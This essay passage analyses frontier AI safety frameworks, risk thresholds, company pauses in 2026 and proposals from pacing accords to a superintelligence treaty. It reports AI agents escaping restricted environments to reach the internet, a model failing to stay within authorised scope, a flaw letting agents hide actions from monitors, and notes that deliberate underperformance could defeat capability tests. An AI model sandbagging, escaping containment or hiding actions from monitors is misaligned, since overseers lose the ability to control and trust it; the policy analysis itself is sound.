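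4. The committee reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation.
5. OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

This saves a company from paying for strong safeguards before it needs them. But the tests have to detect an ability in time, which is harder if a model deliberately underperforms.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that a new model called Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, the highest threshold in its framework, and began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Reaching the top threshold brought stricter conditions but did not prevent Astra's release. OpenAI started releasing the model in September but, as Axios reported, limited its full cyber capabilities to a small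 group of testers.

### Why a threshold is not a limit on risk

A capability threshold specifies when a company should add safeguards, but not how much danger is acceptable afterwards. If criminals tried to use a model for a major attack 100 times a year, the expected number of successful attacks a year would be 100 multiplied by the share of attempts that get past the safeguards and by the chance that each of those succeeds. The figures in the table are invented.

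| Model | Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | Chance that each then succeeds | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold, no special safeguards | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Above the threshold, weaker safeguards | 5% | 2% | 0.1 |
| Above the threshold, stronger safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002 |

The first model is as dangerous as the second, although only the second needs special safeguards. The third is one-fiftieth as dangerous as the second, but both developers could claim to have sufficiently minimised the risk. If the models became popular and criminals made ten times as many attempts, the danger in every row would be ten times greater, even though no model had become more capable.

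Stelling and colleagues find that ten of the twelve companies say little or nothing about monitoring such outside changes. None sets a proper numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to trick the model into helping them.

A company that wanted to limit the risk itself would have to estimate all the figures in the table. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why that is difficult. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a major accident by breaking the accident down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. This works because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI system that people use in open-ended settings. The EU's code of practice asks developers to model risks with "state of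 the art" methods, but doesn't define them, and experts don't agree on what they are.

### Measuring danger against competitors

Some frameworks judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond a chosen baseline, such as systems already available. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer released dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind added a clause on marginal risk to the third version of its framework.

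The reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose two companies offer the more capable model in the table, and criminals use whichever has the weaker safeguards. If company B lets 5% of attempts through, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year whether company A lets through 5% or 0.1%. Company A can truthfully say that relaxing its safeguards to 5% adds no risk. Once it has relaxed them, company B can say the same about keeping its own safeguards weak. If both let through 0.1%, the expected number of attacks would be fifty times lower, but neither company can achieve that alone.

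The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if their competitors proceed with less caution. That is true, but it better supports a common rule than letting each company lower its safeguards to match its competitors. Marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists, is still useful for narrower questions, such as whether publishing a model would give criminals anything they can't already get. A company that uses it should also report the total danger, as Anthropic promised to do.

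### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by borrowing from the others.

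Scores for stating a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, were among the lowest. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and nearly all the others scored below 10%. No company gave both a severity and a probability. For example, xAI's framework covers misuse that causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no limit on how likely such an event may be. Someone could claim to be following it whether they thought the chance was one in two or one in a billion. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, state both the number of deaths and the yearly probability.

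The frameworks were also weak on loss of control, with a median score of 6% for measures against it. Google DeepMind declined to set criteria for how much risk from misaligned models it would accept, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

These grades measure what companies have written, not what they do. A company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. SaferAI, which describes its own standard as aspirational, also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that a company is careless, but much better evidence that an outsider can't use its framework to predict what it will do.

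Companies can also rewrite a framework when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, a model whose cyber capabilities exceeded them, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. Such changes can reflect better knowledge, but xAI gave no explanation that would let outsiders judge whether this one did.

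California's law may encourage developers to write vague frameworks. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a company can lower its risk of fines by committing to less, unless the law also specifies what commitments a framework must include.

### The promise to stop

A framework needs a rule for when a company can't build the required safeguards, and the obvious one is to stop until it can. In Stelling and colleagues' grading, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI came closest to promising this, but each scored only 50%. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical threshold but didn't say whether it would withdraw models already in use. xAI said only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system.

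Anthropic had promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Unlike xAI, Anthropic explained its change at length. The condition about a lead reflects the argument that a pause does little good if a less careful rival takes over. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Another argument for flexibility is that rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk. If a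 single test result would force a company to stop, the people who interpret the test have a strong reason to find it reassuring.

Both arguments have some force, but the new condition fails when it is needed most, in a close race, where companies are under the greatest pressure to cut corners and none has a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would pause in such a race, even if all of them would prefer to. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Stelling and colleagues criticize frameworks in general for this kind of wording, which leaves the decision to executives and gives outsiders little basis for holding them to the commitment.

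Defenders can reply that a promise the company wouldn't have kept was worthless, and dropping such a promise is more honest than breaking it. But the promise at least let employees, journalists and regulators say when Anthropic had broken it.

### The pauses of 2026

Within months of the news site Transformer's report on Anthropic's change, headlined "The end of voluntary pauses", both Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily paused some of their work. They did so after their AI agents got into computer systems they were not supposed to enter.

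OpenAI first stopped some work that let models run code or reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, it halted reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI started that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

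Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber capabilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said this decision was unrelated to any incident.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

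OpenAI has since resumed training, on 1 October according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though it announced this only on 23 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had used AI agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and cut off live internet access during training.

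Outsiders can't fully check whether OpenAI met its condition for resuming. In a separate review earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

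These pauses show that competition does not always prevent a leading developer from stopping. They were also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Experts told Fortune that the computing costs of investigating the first incident alone were probably between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

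But the pauses were short, and several came after something had already gone wrong. At the rate of progress in Gan's model, 11 days of pure safety research would reduce the danger by only about 8%. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI was fixing specific security flaws, and a quick fix can remove much of a specific danger. Nothing suggests that it was trying to solve the general problem of controlling more capable models.

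### Arguing for safety before continuing

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, proposed a different test. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most capable models. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

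Under a threshold rule, a company may carry on as usual until a test reveals a dangerous ability. A requirement for a safety case makes the company argue for safety before each step. The argument can take three forms, which Stelling and colleagues distinguish:

- **Inability:** the model can't do the dangerous thing.
- **Control:** the model could do it, but the safeguards would stop it.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try.

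Inability arguments get weaker as models become more capable. Control arguments looked weaker after OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, though each repair should make these arguments stronger again. Alignment arguments depend on evidence about how a model behaves when nobody is watching, which is the hardest kind to get.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) shows how the company combines these arguments. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it relies more on alignment once people are using the model. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company also confirms that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

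OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. Its proposal also shares the frameworks' main weakness, the lack of a stated limit like the one a nuclear operator argues its plant meets. Without such a limit, nobody can say how good an AI developer's argument for safety has to be.

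### Agreeing on a pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

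Amodei evidently accepts a lot of danger for now. Scher and colleagues report that he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, yet his company keeps building more capable models. This is consistent if he thinks others would otherwise build them less carefully, which is the argument from marginal risk again. None of his three steps sets a limit on risk. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the evidence for slowing down, but somebody would still need the authority to act on it.

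InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a more specific proposal a few hours after Amodei presented ideas for legislation. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became much more capable than they could understand. The limits would rise as people's own abilities and their confidence in safety methods grew. Before each model that crossed a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

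This is clearer than most frameworks about what evidence would allow progress to continue, but it still sets limits on capability instead of risk. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

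Perplexity has the advantage of changing smoothly as models improve. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the limit. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

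But common standards would address the problem of the two companies with weak safeguards. OpenAI says it chose to pause without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. If all developers had to follow the same rules, caution would no longer put the most careful company at a competitive disadvantage.

### Stopping until it is safe

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be developed safely and controllably.

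The statement doesn't specify an acceptable probability of disaster, but it sets conditions for ending the ban. Scientists might never agree, and a few determined sceptics shouldn't be able to block a safe technology forever, so a workable version would have to specify how broad the consensus must be and how safe the technology must be. The requirement for public support is easier to defend because it gives the people who would bear the risk some say in it, as Häggström wants.

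Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would put such a ban into practice. They consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments impose strict precautions on nuclear power for dangers that are far smaller and less likely. They would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers had solved the critical alignment problems, which could take decades.

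The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced the treaty. Its rules would depend on how many arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the treaty's maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, because those methods could make smaller models dangerous. To make cheating harder, it would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

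Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, end the United States' technological lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They think racing ahead would be worse. They also concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty.

A wait of decades isn't absurd if one accepts their estimate of the danger. In the illustration of Binder's rule, humanity did best to wait about 24 years when the launch risk began at 20%. That result assumed steady progress in safety research, but under the treaty researchers would have to work mainly with models no more capable than existing ones. If most of the progress comes from studying the finished system, as Bostrom expects, much of the delay would be wasted. The case for stopping early is much stronger if early research stays useful, as in Gan's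 main scenario.

The treaty's drafters also don't name a probability at which the halt should end, though they rule out 10%.

### Preparing for surprises

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject attempts to choose an acceptable probability of catastrophe. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology" and that estimates of its existential danger have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no similar past events or precise model to work from, so their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

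They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements later removed most of the doubt. The comparison supports doing more research, but measuring the asteroid didn't make it more dangerous, whereas research on AI risk often requires more capable systems, which are the source of the danger.

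Narayanan and Kapoor also object to limiting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. But the same objection applies to developers, since people can just as reasonably reject the belief that a powerful model is safe enough to build near them. Hansson's right not to be exposed to other people's risks would require justification from developers as well as from those who want to restrict them.

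Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong, rather than restrict who can build AI. Many of their recommendations, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. They would also cautiously promote competition and openly available models, so that defenders have access to good AI and no single company has too much power. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

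They therefore accept an unmeasured risk of catastrophe to reduce the danger from concentrated power. They would reconsider if the trajectory of AI changed. For that to work, governments would have to decide beforehand what counts as a change, because no one can withdraw a model that is already openly available.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for their view. They had argued that a system must prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, but several of the incidents happened during training or testing, before any customer trusted the system. However, the companies survived the incidents, learned from them and improved their defences, which is how resilience is supposed to work. Their recovery is reassuring about harms of a similar size, but not about extinction.

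### A government that refuses to slow down

The US government has refused to slow AI development. In late September 2026, President Donald Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and then promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. A supporter could cite Cowen's argument that waiting might let China take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate a six-month gap between the two countries, so this is a serious concern if America stops alone, but not if both stop together.

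On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The US government has not set a maximum acceptable risk or said what evidence would make it slow development. But in September it announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which could help it learn of dangers sooner.

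The accord could still improve on the frameworks if the companies kept to it. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve, including OpenAI and Meta, a score of zero for internal audit. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can confirm that staff ran the tests and wrote the reports, not that the remaining danger is acceptable.
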